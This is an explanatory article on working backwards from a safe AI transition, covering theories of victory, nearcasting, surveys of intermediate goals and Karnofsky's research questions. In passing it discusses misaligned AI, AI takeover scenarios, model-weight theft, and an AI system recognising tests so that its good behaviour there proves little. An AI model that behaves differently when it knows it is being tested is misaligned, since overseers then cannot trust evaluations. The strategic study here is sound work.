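# Working backwards from a safe AI transition to a list of requirements

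## What working backwards from a safe AI transition means

Backchaining is a way of planning that starts from a desired outcome. The planner asks what would have to happen just before that outcome, then what would have to happen before that, and so on until the answer is something a person can do now. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, people use backchaining to work out which research, rules and institutions a safe AI transition would need. A safe AI transition is the arrival of very powerful AI without a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, though writers disagree about what else it must include. The result is usually a list of open questions, goals, projects or tasks small enough to hand to one person.

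Planning a trip is a simple example of working backwards. Someone wants to attend a friend's wedding abroad on 1 June, so they must board a plane on 31 May. To board it they need a valid passport, and theirs has expired. A new one takes six weeks, so they must apply by the middle of April. The application needs a photograph, so the first step is to have one taken this afternoon.

In forward-chaining, the planner looks at the actions available now and chooses those that seem to improve matters. The same guest might take sensible steps like buying a present and comparing hotels without renewing the expired passport. Some AI researchers prefer forward-chaining because it doesn't require a picture of the whole route, which they doubt anyone has. A forward-chained plan can look like one made by working backwards, since anyone can pick a project first and then write a chain from the outcome back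 to it.

### Where the method comes from

The mathematician George Pólya described working backwards in *How to Solve It* (1945) and credited the idea to the ancient Greek geometers. One of his puzzles is to bring exactly six quarts of water from a river with a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. Six quarts would remain in the large pail if one filled it and poured out exactly three. The small pail would take exactly three if it already held one quart. One quart remains in the large pail after filling it and pouring off four quarts twice. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built a related procedure into a computer program, which they presented in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1959). The program compared the present state with the goal and searched for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet apply that operation, it set a new goal of making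 the operation applicable.

Energy researchers applied backward planning to policy. In *Energy Backcasting* (1982), John Robinson proposed that analysts describe a desirable energy future, rather than ask which was most likely, and then work back to the present to see whether it was feasible and which policies would lead to it. Philanthropy has a similar idea, the theory of change, which is an account of how and why a programme is expected to produce its results. Carol Weiss, who studied the evaluation of social programmes, argued in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) that community initiatives should spell out the assumptions linking each activity to the next result, so that evaluators could check each link separately.

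Lists of requirements for a safe AI transition resemble Robinson's and Weiss's cases more than Pólya's. In Pólya's pail puzzle, every pour has a known result and anyone can see when a pail holds six quarts, whereas in policy each link is a guess about how people and institutions will behave.

### Transformative AI and the two problems

The outcome at the far end of these chains concerns transformative AI, a term that the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy adopted. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined it, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed test with three ways to pass:

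- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do, at roughly the cost of employing people, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology with AI at its centre that itself becomes the main driver of the transition

The definition of transformative AI doesn't require consciousness or even broad ability. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, gave an extreme example in *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*. He wrote that a few narrow systems would count if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this caused a large nuclear war. Readers often miss how large a change the term implies, and in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative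 AI”*, he reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

Most lists assume that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, poses two problems. Karnofsky described them as two phases in his 2023 *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. The first is the initial alignment problem, in which developers have to build AI of roughly human ability that is both very powerful and safe. He thought this might prove trivial or extremely hard. The second is the deployment problem, in which the technology for making such systems safe exists but someone may still deploy a dangerous one.

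Solving the first problem does not solve the second. Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) describes the dilemma of a cautious developer, who may cause a catastrophe by moving too fast but may let someone more reckless get ahead by moving too slowly. Even if safety added only about ten per cent to the effort of building a powerful system, Karnofsky found the prospect nerve-wracking, because so many different builders might not make that extra effort.

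### An AI example, three steps back

The discussion of information security in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* can be used to work backwards from an outcome in which transformative AI arrives without a catastrophe. For that to happen, careless or hostile groups must not deploy a powerful, unsafe system while cautious developers are still working on protections. Those groups must therefore be unable to steal such a system. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and a thief who copies them has most of what is needed to run it. The playbook treats even imperfect security as valuable because, if a theft takes months, those months may be enough for safe AI to do a great deal of protective work.

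The third step is a job someone could do this year. A security engineer at an AI company could reduce the number of accounts and machines with access to the weights, then bring in outside testers to try to steal the weights. Karnofsky thought a handful of very good security people could make a large difference, and that a company could probably make theft difficult and unreliable even for a state.

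However, the steps in this chain don't guarantee one another. A careless group could train a dangerous system itself instead of stealing one, so perfect security at one company would not guarantee the first step back. A fuller version of the chain would branch there, with one branch for theft and others for systems that groups train themselves. Each branch would lead to different work for different people.

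### How it differs from forecasting and threat modelling

Forecasting means estimating what will happen. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Such estimates help show how urgent the matter is, but not what anyone should do about it. A backchain can be sound even if the planner thinks the outcome is improbable. Forecasts can still be part of a backchain. For example, the wedding guest's deadline depends on a prediction that a passport will take six weeks.

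Threat modelling starts from a bad outcome and works out how it would come about. *Defusing AGI Danger*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, compares this with backchaining, using the example of a bomb about to explode. Backchaining from "nobody gets hurt" suggests defusing the bomb, which requires knowing about bombs, which suggests taking a class, and there is no time for that. Asking why the explosion would hurt people identifies three conditions: fragments will fly, people are standing close by, and nothing shields them. Changing any one of these conditions would prevent the injury, for instance by moving the people away.

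The essay then does the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can. It takes researcher Richard Ngo's argument that AGI could be dangerous and looks for the premises most likely to fail. Preventing AGI from being built seems hard, given the money at stake. The premises that AGIs will be autonomous agents and that their goals will differ from human ones look less certain. The essay derives six research questions from these two premises, including how to stop an AI's goals from growing large in scope.

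Backchaining can make a planner focus on one path when several exist. Threat modelling may have a worse weakness. If disaster happens by default, removing one cause of it gives little assurance of safety, just as checking the first ten lines of a thousand-line program gives little assurance that it has no bugs. The threat model may also be wrong. Someone convinced that AI will rewrite its own code might spend years preventing that while the real danger lies elsewhere. *Defusing AGI Danger* therefore recommends backchaining to people who expect disaster by default, and finds threat modelling more useful the more one expects things to go well.

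In the discussion under the essay, its author leaned towards the view that someone unsure which method is right should put all their effort into the likelier one. The author compared this to guessing a random digit that is 1 four times out of five, where the best strategy is to guess 1 every time. A commenter replied that research has diminishing returns, and modelled the value of work on each method as the logarithm of the hours spent on it. If there is an 80 per cent chance that backchaining is the right method, and it gets a share *x* of the hours, the quantity to maximise is 0.8 log *x* + 0.2 log (1 − *x*). The maximum is at *x* = 0.8, so in this model each method's share of the hours should equal its probability of being right. If every hour were worth as much as the last, it would be best to put all the hours into the likelier method.

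### Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy and the need for a list

Karnofsky spent the first part of his career looking for charities with good evidence behind them. He recounts in *Most Important Century* that he co-founded GiveWell, which worked on global health and development, and later Open Philanthropy, which took more risks. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), it had given away $7 billion by September 2026 and was on track to give $2 billion that year.

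Open Philanthropy says Karnofsky left in 2024. In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and a co-founder (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). The marriage gives him a large financial stake in the company's success, which is relevant to reading his lists, including those he wrote before taking the job. The 2023 playbook, for example, describes a successful and careful AI company as one of the main hopes, and it discloses the connection.

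A list of requirements gives a funder something to aim for when it can't measure the final outcome. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), the organisation contrasts causes where it can measure results with causes where it mostly cannot. Its work on lead poisoning aims to lower the amount of lead in people's bodies, and surveys can track both that and more immediate measures, such as lead in spices and paint. Nobody can measure the probability of a global catastrophe in a comparable way. In such areas, Coefficient Giving relies more on intermediate goals, which are changes in the world that it expects to make the outcome it wants more likely.

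For AI, choosing those goals proved hard. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or raise it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He asked the same about speeding up AI in general, which might make politics less zero-sum but also leave less time to prepare. A funder could therefore do harm by achieving either goal. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser listed this lack of clarity among the bottlenecks that had kept Open Philanthropy from moving money into AI governance as quickly as it wished.

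The kind of chain a funder hopes to find has at least one precedent, which Muehlhauser cited as an inspiration. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the spread of its nuclear weapons. The task force briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law to help former Soviet states decommission their stockpiles. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The foundations, however, already knew that they wanted fewer loose warheads.

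Karnofsky ran into the same difficulty when he wrote for the public. His "most important century" series argued that transformative AI would probably arrive within decades. He ended it with *Call to vigilance* (2021) instead of the usual call to action, explaining that too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would harm. He described his own mood as a mix of "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". He asked readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could find, and otherwise to get into a better position to act later by learning about AI and the relevant policy, steering their careers towards those areas, and meeting others with the same concern. He also offered a form where people could leave their details in case someone later needed their skills.

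That was reasonable advice for people with time to prepare, but it gave a funder with billions of dollars very little to fund. Five months later, in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky wrote that until research made more progress there would be "relatively few tangible, well-targeted ways" to use money or political influence to improve the odds. He then listed the questions he most wanted answered. By July 2025, when the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he could name 39 projects he was excited to see people take on.

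## Choosing an end state and deriving intermediate goals

When planners work backwards, their list of requirements depends on the outcome they start from. Suppose a town floods every few years and its council wants nobody to drown. It could keep the river out of the houses, which takes a levee, pumps and people to maintain them, or move everyone off the low ground, which takes money to buy the houses and somewhere to build new ones. Both plans need an accurate flood map. But a levee makes people less willing to move, and each house the council buys leaves the levee with less to protect. Until the council chooses between them, it can order the map but can't judge whether building the levee would be progress.

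People who want a safe AI transition agree that it must not end in catastrophe, but they picture very different end states for the world. In one, nobody has built AI much more capable than people. In another, such AI exists and does much of the work of running the world. Working backwards from each end state gives different intermediate goals.

### Existential security and theories of victory

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, proposed existential security as a standard for end states. The world meets this standard when the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is almost zero and will stay that low permanently, or at least until people have had time to plan their future carefully. Such a catastrophe could be human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or a permanent dystopia. A theory of victory, a term from warfare, describes an end state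 of this kind and how to reach it.

The risk has to be negligible because small yearly risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* every year, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 63 per cent, a figure given in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier essay from the same group. The essay therefore favours end states in which the risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and shrank by a twentieth each year, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time would be about 18 per cent.

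A constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough. The group gives the example of an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. This standard is less strict than it sounds, because at a constant risk, an expected thousand years means a one in a thousand chance of failure each year, or nearly 10 per cent per century.

The end state must also leave humanity able to change its mind, so a perfectly secure world under a permanent dictator would not qualify. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. It must also specify what people should do, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The theory should work under different assumptions about when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. For this reason, Convergence Analysis expects a good theory to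 consist of several if-then plans.

The group starts from success instead of listing the dangers and dealing with each. It compares this choice to learning chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise every opening trap. Dealing with each danger separately might also mean that work against one undoes work against another. The chess comparison is generous to this approach, since players have tried those arrangements in many games and nobody has yet tried a theory of victory for AI.

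Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate end states and doesn't choose between them. In one, a moratorium, countries agree to prevent AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. While the moratorium holds, nobody faces the danger from AI beyond that threshold, and people could lift it once they had robust safeguards. But anyone who broke it might gain a decisive advantage, so enforcing it would require international institutions with effective control over computing power. The record of such cooperation is mixed. The group says efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have largely worked since the Cold War, but disarmament has gone less well.

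An "AI leviathan" is a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to stop anyone else from building transformative AI. The first developer could set it up alone, or several could do so together. It would solve the moratorium's enforcement problem, but if its makers made a mistake, there might be no way to correct it. The group suggests that a leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative system is more likely to pursue bad goals than an ordinary moratorium is to succeed. That test can give the wrong answer. If the first system has a 30 per cent chance of bad goals and a moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of success, the leviathan fails the test, although it could have up to a 70 per cent chance of working. Comparing the leviathan's chance of success with the moratorium's would make more sense.

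Defensive acceleration, a term from Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, means using AI to develop protective technology, such as defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, faster than offensive technology. It wouldn't permanently rule out any technology. However, companies seeking profit have little reason to favour defence, and people can't always tell beforehand whether an invention will mostly help attackers or defenders. The group thinks defensive acceleration might work better alongside another theory than alone.

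Two people can agree on an end state and still disagree about the intermediate goals. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. He proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he rejected preventive war, which he expected to leave Western Europe in ruins. Russell's plan relied on American military superiority, while Einstein's depended on the Soviet Union accepting an offer to join. The world instead got deterrence through the threat of mutual destruction. Convergence Analysis doesn't count this as existential security, because deterrence works only as long as nuclear powers behave rationally.

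### Two end states worked backwards

One possible end state is a lasting halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until the field has justified confidence that progress can safely resume. Before the moratorium, countries would together build an off switch, the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities.

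A halt can last only if nobody anywhere can train a forbidden system unnoticed. The largest training runs use many specialised chips, so governments would need to know where the chips are and how they are used. No government is likely to accept this unless its rivals do too, so at least the United States and China need an agreement that lets each verify the other's compliance.

Better algorithms would also let developers do more with fewer chips. Convergence Analysis quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, who would therefore lower the limit on computing power over the years. Somebody would have to track research on better algorithms, and perhaps restrict it. One reader of the group's essay guessed that controlling data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years, but that a permanent ban would have to cover personal computers. The weights of powerful existing models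 must stay secure, or someone could develop the models further in secret.

A very different end state is a handover to trusted AI, in which people give the job of keeping later systems safe, and gradually other decisions too, to AI systems they have good reason to trust. *What does success look like*, an essay on how AI safety might succeed, observes that a process like this is in some ways easier to describe than a final goal, but that one must then be sure the process will work. Developers would need a way to check what an AI system is aiming at, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of that if the system can recognise a test. They would also need the system to be at least as good at safety research as they are, and they would have to prevent anyone from stealing it or tampering with it. Finally, they would need time to run their checks, which they would lack if a rival were only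 weeks behind and unwilling to wait.

| Intermediate goal | For a lasting halt | For a handover to trusted AI | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights of powerful models | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| An agreement between leading countries that each can check | Needed indefinitely | Needed while checks are under way, unless one developer is far ahead | Partly |
| Track advanced chips and their use | Needed | Useful for enforcing a temporary slowdown | Partly |
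| Track or restrict research that reduces the computing power needed | Needed | Not needed | No |
| Methods for checking an AI system's aims | Needed only before lifting the halt | Needed | Partly |
| AI that is good at safety research | Forbidden if it passes the threshold | Needed | No |

Even where supporters of a halt and supporters of a handover partly share a goal, they would disagree about the terms of a treaty. Supporters of a halt want inspections with no end date, while supporters of a handover want a pause of perhaps a year and a clause that lets them end it early. The two groups conflict more directly over using AI for safety research. A system good enough to take over that work would probably be good at AI research in general, so supporters of a handover need to build something that a halt might forbid.

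*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine visions of how the world might manage powerful AI. It finds that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all of them, but that increasing the United States' lead over China is worth much less in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

Which vision looks best also depends on facts nobody knows yet. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a bid for strategic advantage and a global moratorium. Cooperation does best when transformative AI is far off and alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) is fairly easy. Shorter timelines can favour a bid for advantage, especially if international cooperation looks unlikely. But extremely short timelines may make a moratorium necessary, even though the analysis rates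 it the least viable of the three. So knowing that transformative AI will arrive soon would not be enough to decide which goals to pursue.

### Nearcasting: fixing one scenario

As a funder, Karnofsky found that the same action could help or harm depending on how AI developed. Karnofsky's *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022) proposed fixing one scenario and working out what people should do in it. A nearcast answers strategic questions by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting, in which analysts estimate who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the winner on the real date.

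The first step is to choose somebody who has decisions to make. Karnofsky used Magma, an imaginary AI company that he borrowed from an analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He then fixed its circumstances:

- Magma has good reason to believe that it can soon build AI able to automate scientific and technological research, say within a year.
- It trains its AI by trial and error on many kinds of task, with people approving or disapproving of the results.
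- It can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety's sake without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe one.
- The rest of the world has changed fairly little. Developers still can't say much about what happens inside a model. AI has many new commercial uses, but it has not pushed economic growth above 30 per cent a year or given anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

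The next step is to ask what Magma should do in this scenario. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) goes through the strategies Magma could use to make its AI safe and why they might or might not work. Karnofsky planned to turn next to when Magma should deploy its system, and what Magma and an imaginary international agency should use safe AI to do. The last step is to relax the assumptions and see how the advice changes if transformative AI takes longer or comes from different techniques.

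Fixing the scenario greatly narrows the planning problem, from "What would help?" to what one company should do if it has a dangerous system, about a year's notice and some time to spare. Karnofsky also argued that the early arrival of transformative AI is the case most worth preparing for, because the world would look more like the nearcast and people would have little time to think once events began. He thought planners might also learn something by repeating the exercise and seeing how their conclusions changed, though he considered this a poor feedback loop that was only better than none.

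Working backwards from a nearcast won't reveal requirements that are already met in the scenario. Karnofsky assumes that Magma has 6 to 24 months to spare, so a planner who copied Magma's to-do list would miss the need to obtain that time. For a real company with a competitor three weeks behind, obtaining it might be the most important goal, and would require a technical lead, an agreement or a law.

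People can also disagree when they assume the same scenario. Two researchers who later extended the exercise put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at 25 per cent and 56 per cent. One thought doubling the effort to reduce AI risk would change the risk by about 3 per cent in relative terms, and the other thought about 0.4 per cent.

A more general objection is that readers take a single vivid story too seriously. *AI Preparedness*, a Centre for Future Generations report for European policymakers, warns that those who bet heavily on one outcome may be unprepared for another. It instead looks for policies that do well in five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement.

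Karnofsky accepted much of the objection. He expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight, and he thought his own probably made the change from an ordinary world to a transformed one too sudden. But he replied that some features of a scenario are safer to rely on than others. One can reasonably predict that the world will warm over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. Similarly, in Magma's case, the difficulty of seeing inside an AI system is a safer assumption than the 6 to 24 months.

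### Six stories of success

Another way to avoid depending on one story is to write several. Hobbhahn, Räuker, Mühlhäuser and colleagues (2022), in *What success looks like*, did this in a forum post that quoted Karnofsky's call for a realistic best case. They sketched six ways in which the arrival of transformative AI could go well:

- Alignment turns out to be much easier than expected.
- Many technical and political safeguards work together, so that one catches what another misses.
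- An AI system at a finance firm crashes the stock market, and governments respond with strict regulation.
- The first transformative system happens to be aligned by luck, and its operators use it to make later systems safe.
- The United States and China agree to restrict dangerous development.
- One government gets so far ahead that it can afford to be careful.

Each story comes with a list of "catalysts", things that would make it more likely, such as whistleblower protection, international treaties and information security. This is backchaining from several end states, and some stories are much more useful for this than others. For example, nobody can work towards alignment being easy. The lucky story gives people something to do only after the luck has happened, when someone must persuade the operators to use their system well.

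The accident story is awkward because nobody should try to cause an accident. A planner could still prepare for one by drafting good rules before the public demands them. A reader of *What success looks like* doubted that this would work. If one country's AI caused a disaster, other countries might blame that country and fix only the particular weakness. New rules might also cover only AI use in the industry involved, leaving companies free to develop more powerful systems.

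Another reader asked how long any of these successes would last. The reply was that no realistic scenario felt more stable than nuclear weapons seem today. By the standard Convergence Analysis later set, the most realistic success stories might therefore not count as victories. A planner can look for a more demanding end state or treat an unstable success as a way to gain time. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* allows for the second option when a lasting solution is out of reach. That option adds a requirement, since someone has to use the time to find a more permanent solution.

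### Muehlhauser's diagnosis

In 2021, Muehlhauser described the underlying problem as a lack of strategic clarity. People working on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape AI's effects, knew of few intermediate goals that were clearly worth pursuing. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and they agreed on very little. For example, they disagreed about whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had been in the field long enough to hold firm views.

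He distinguished agreement from clarity. Open Philanthropy didn't need experts to agree before it spent large sums on a goal, but he took their disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard to resolve, and harder than those in pandemic preparedness, which it also funded.

The lack of clear goals made two other shortages worse. Few people shared Open Philanthropy's concern for the very long-term future, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. With a clear goal, Open Philanthropy could have paid people who didn't share that concern. An engineer, for example, can protect model weights without holding any view about humanity's future. But finding those goals required research, and Muehlhauser found it difficult to define research projects that would help if the researchers weren't thinking about the long term themselves.

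He therefore advised people who don't yet know what to push for to build skills and credibility, so that they can act when the answer becomes clearer. He guessed that the most important decisions might fall within a "crunch time" of 1 to 20 years, most likely beginning between 2025 and 2060. He welcomed others to look for goals themselves, but cautioned that several people, including him, had tried without clearly improving matters.

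A reader with experience of long-term planning in government was surprised by this caution. The reader had seen almost no published work listing plausible goals, yet had found it fairly easy to identify some, such as ensuring that the people with influence over AI are well equipped to make good decisions at the critical moment. Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of this work had been done privately, but that it usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. People disagreed even about whether to make governments smarter about AI policy. Some objected less because they thought it would do harm than because they thought it wouldn't matter enough.

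People may disagree about goals because they disagree about nearly everything behind them. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, took this view in *Components of strategic clarity*, part of a series that sorts the field into fifteen strategic perspectives. He defined a perspective as a cluster of views in four parts: assumptions about the technical and political problem, a loose theory of victory, some favourite historical analogies, and the goals and actions that follow. For example, someone who thinks alignment is very hard may picture success as a halt to AI development, compare AI to nuclear weapons and want inspectors in data centres. Another person, who thinks alignment is manageable, may picture success under a careful leader and want that leader to move fast, as in the Apollo programme. If they argue only about inspectors, neither is likely to persuade the other, because they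 still disagree about how hard alignment is.

### The 2022 survey of intermediate goals

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) describes a survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Michael Aird and Max Räuker, who worked at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and other organisations, ran it in October and November 2022. They sent it to 229 people they had reason to believe were knowledgeable about AI governance from a long-term point of view, and received 107 responses.

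The questionnaire asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals. It defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, developing cheaper malaria vaccines would be a goal at about this level of specificity. Respondents could suggest further goals. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

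Another question was about each respondent's theory of victory, the main high-level plan they would propose for getting lasting good outcomes. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* lists the survey's five categories:

- An international body monitors AI and prevents unsafe development and deployment.
- The United States, probably with its allies, uses its influence to prevent them.
- Leading companies give safety higher priority, coordinate with one another and support measures that reduce risk.
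- One company builds a minimally aligned AGI and uses it to end the period of acute danger.
- Humanity "muddles through" with many different methods and adaptable institutions.

The categories matter for reading any ranking of goals. Giving one American company a large lead could be essential if that company is to end the period of danger by itself, but it could wreck negotiations over an international body. If half the respondents strongly favoured funding this goal and half strongly opposed it, the average would be the same as if nobody cared either way. To interpret the ratings of the 53 goals, readers need to see how opinion divides as well as the averages, preferably with separate results for supporters of each theory.

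Rethink Priorities left the ratings out of its public announcement, which doesn't name the most or least popular goals. It put a summary of the results in an online folder that readers had to request access to, with a policy on what they could share. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, explaining that his view of the risks and benefits had changed and that so many people had requested access that the folder had apparently reached its limit. The sharing policy stayed in place. This caution is understandable, since the document shows which policies a group of insiders would like to see funded. But it makes the survey a poor basis for public agreement, because people can't easily debate figures they may not freely repeat.

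The survey has limits too. The organisers picked the 229 people, and 122 of them didn't answer. People who share a concern about the long-term future may also share blind spots. The funding question mixes a goal's value with other matters, such as whether money can advance it and whether someone else already funds it. The survey also closed in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, before AI began to get much more attention from governments and the public, so some goals that looked politically hopeless then may have become more feasible.

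A survey may be the wrong tool for finding good goals. Whether a goal helps depends on the steps that connect it to the end state, and a goal can be popular even if nobody has checked one of those steps. A survey is better for finding which steps people disagree about, so that someone can examine them.

### Surveys since 2022

People agree much more readily about what AI companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, who rated their agreement with 50 statements about good practice. Of the 92 invited, 51 replied, and agreement averaged 85.2 per cent. Someone can support a company practice without having a theory of victory, since careful companies would help under most such theories. Respondents also didn't have to choose between practices, as a funder with a fixed budget does.

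Agreement of this kind hasn't given the field a common strategy. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, found that the field still lacked clarity over its different research programmes. People now discuss a halt more openly. None of the survey's five theories mentions one by name, although an international body could impose one. In 2024 Convergence Analysis put a moratorium first among its candidates, and in 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged the United States to start building the ability to halt dangerous AI activities.

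Definitions of a safe end state have also become more demanding. Delaney and colleagues ask how each of their nine visions would deal with misaligned AI, wars over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. Even if AI does exactly what its developers intend, the transition could still fail if they use it to take control of the world.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees where the field should put more or less effort. Of the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to take over. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

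The poll differs too much from the 2022 survey to show that anyone changed their mind. It covered broad areas of risk instead of 53 goals, and it went to a different group of people. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had given them memos recommending more work on human takeover. The organisers replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. Respondents who thought AGI would probably arrive by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

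## Karnofsky's 2022 list of research questions

People often disagree about intermediate goals because nobody knows the relevant facts, such as how hard it will be to make AI pursue its developers' aims. In February 2022 Karnofsky listed eleven questions of this kind in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. He was working backwards from Open Philanthropy's goal of spending large sums on a safe AI transition. To do that, it had to know which changes in the world would help, so it first needed well-argued best guesses about how AI would develop and which outcomes to prefer.

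### Why knowledge came first

Karnofsky thought there were few good ways to spend money yet, largely because a funder might do harm by achieving its goal. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this problem "sign uncertainty". Suppose achieving a goal has a 60 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value is 20 units, a fifth of what it would be if the good outcome were certain. At even odds the expected value would be zero, so the goal would not be worth funding even if it were cheap.

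Sign uncertainty affects some goals much more than others. It is severe for a goal like speeding up AI in one country. But Karnofsky worked through many imaginary situations in which a company is close to transformative AI, and protecting the system from theft looked extremely important in a broad range of them. He also favoured building up money and connections while the research went on. The lack of answers was a good reason to hold back from the most disputed goals, but less so for the rest.

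Karnofsky wanted an answer that looked like a good bet, though not a certain one, after the best reasoning and discussion one could reasonably expect, with no strong objection left unconsidered. The answer would still have to convince the people who control the money. Muehlhauser had found that private research on goals rarely convinced anyone who wasn't already sympathetic, so even a correct answer might change nothing.

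The argument also assumes that people can make progress on the questions, which Karnofsky called "vague, open-ended, and generally intimidating". He thought a talented generalist with no background in AI could within a year become one of the 25 people with the broadest knowledge of alignment research. One commenter doubted this, because useful work would require understanding how AI capabilities develop. Another asked for past examples of research that had improved strategic clarity and could offer only two, which is little evidence that such research usually succeeds. The two were a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive and the wartime insight of Niels Bohr and other physicists that a few nuclear powers might stay at peace with one another.

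The list also rests on the assumption that people should answer its questions now, before AI can help. *Which questions can't we punt*, a later essay on research priorities, argues that strategy researchers should concentrate on what people must know before AI greatly expands their capacity for such research. It guesses that this capacity will be 100 times greater in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. Questions about AI's early effects need answers before then, while those about space law or the welfare of AI systems can mostly wait.

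A commenter on that essay worked out how much this should matter. A 50 per cent chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, making today's work nearly worthless, only halves the value of working on it now, and one question can easily be more than twice as valuable as another. At a 90 per cent chance, the value falls to about a tenth. The commenter thought few questions would reach 90 per cent, since AI might improve at engineering before philosophy, or outsiders might not have access to the best systems. A co-author replied that such confidence was often reasonable. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

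### The eleven questions

Karnofsky grouped the questions under alignment, strategy and takeoff dynamics. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to transformative.

| Group | Question | Decision that an answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How hard will alignment be? | Whether to campaign for caution or help careful developers move faster |
| Alignment | Which experimental results would change people's minds about that? | Which experiments to fund, and which results to ask forecasters to predict |
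| Alignment | Which well-scoped research is likely to help with the hardest parts? | Where to offer grants and fellowships to newcomers |
| Alignment | Which result would deserve a $1 billion prize? | Whether to offer the prize, and for what |
| Strategy | How do the possible long-run outcomes compare in value? | How to trade the risk of misaligned AI against the risk of AI in the wrong hands |
| Strategy | How do medium-run outcomes compare, such as which country develops transformative AI first? | Whether to spend billions on making one of them likelier |
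| Strategy | What would a realistic best case look like? | What AI companies and governments try to achieve together |
| Strategy | What should a company or government do when it is close to transformative AI? | What it should prepare today |
| Takeoff | Which early uses of AI will matter most? | Which industries to study or work in |
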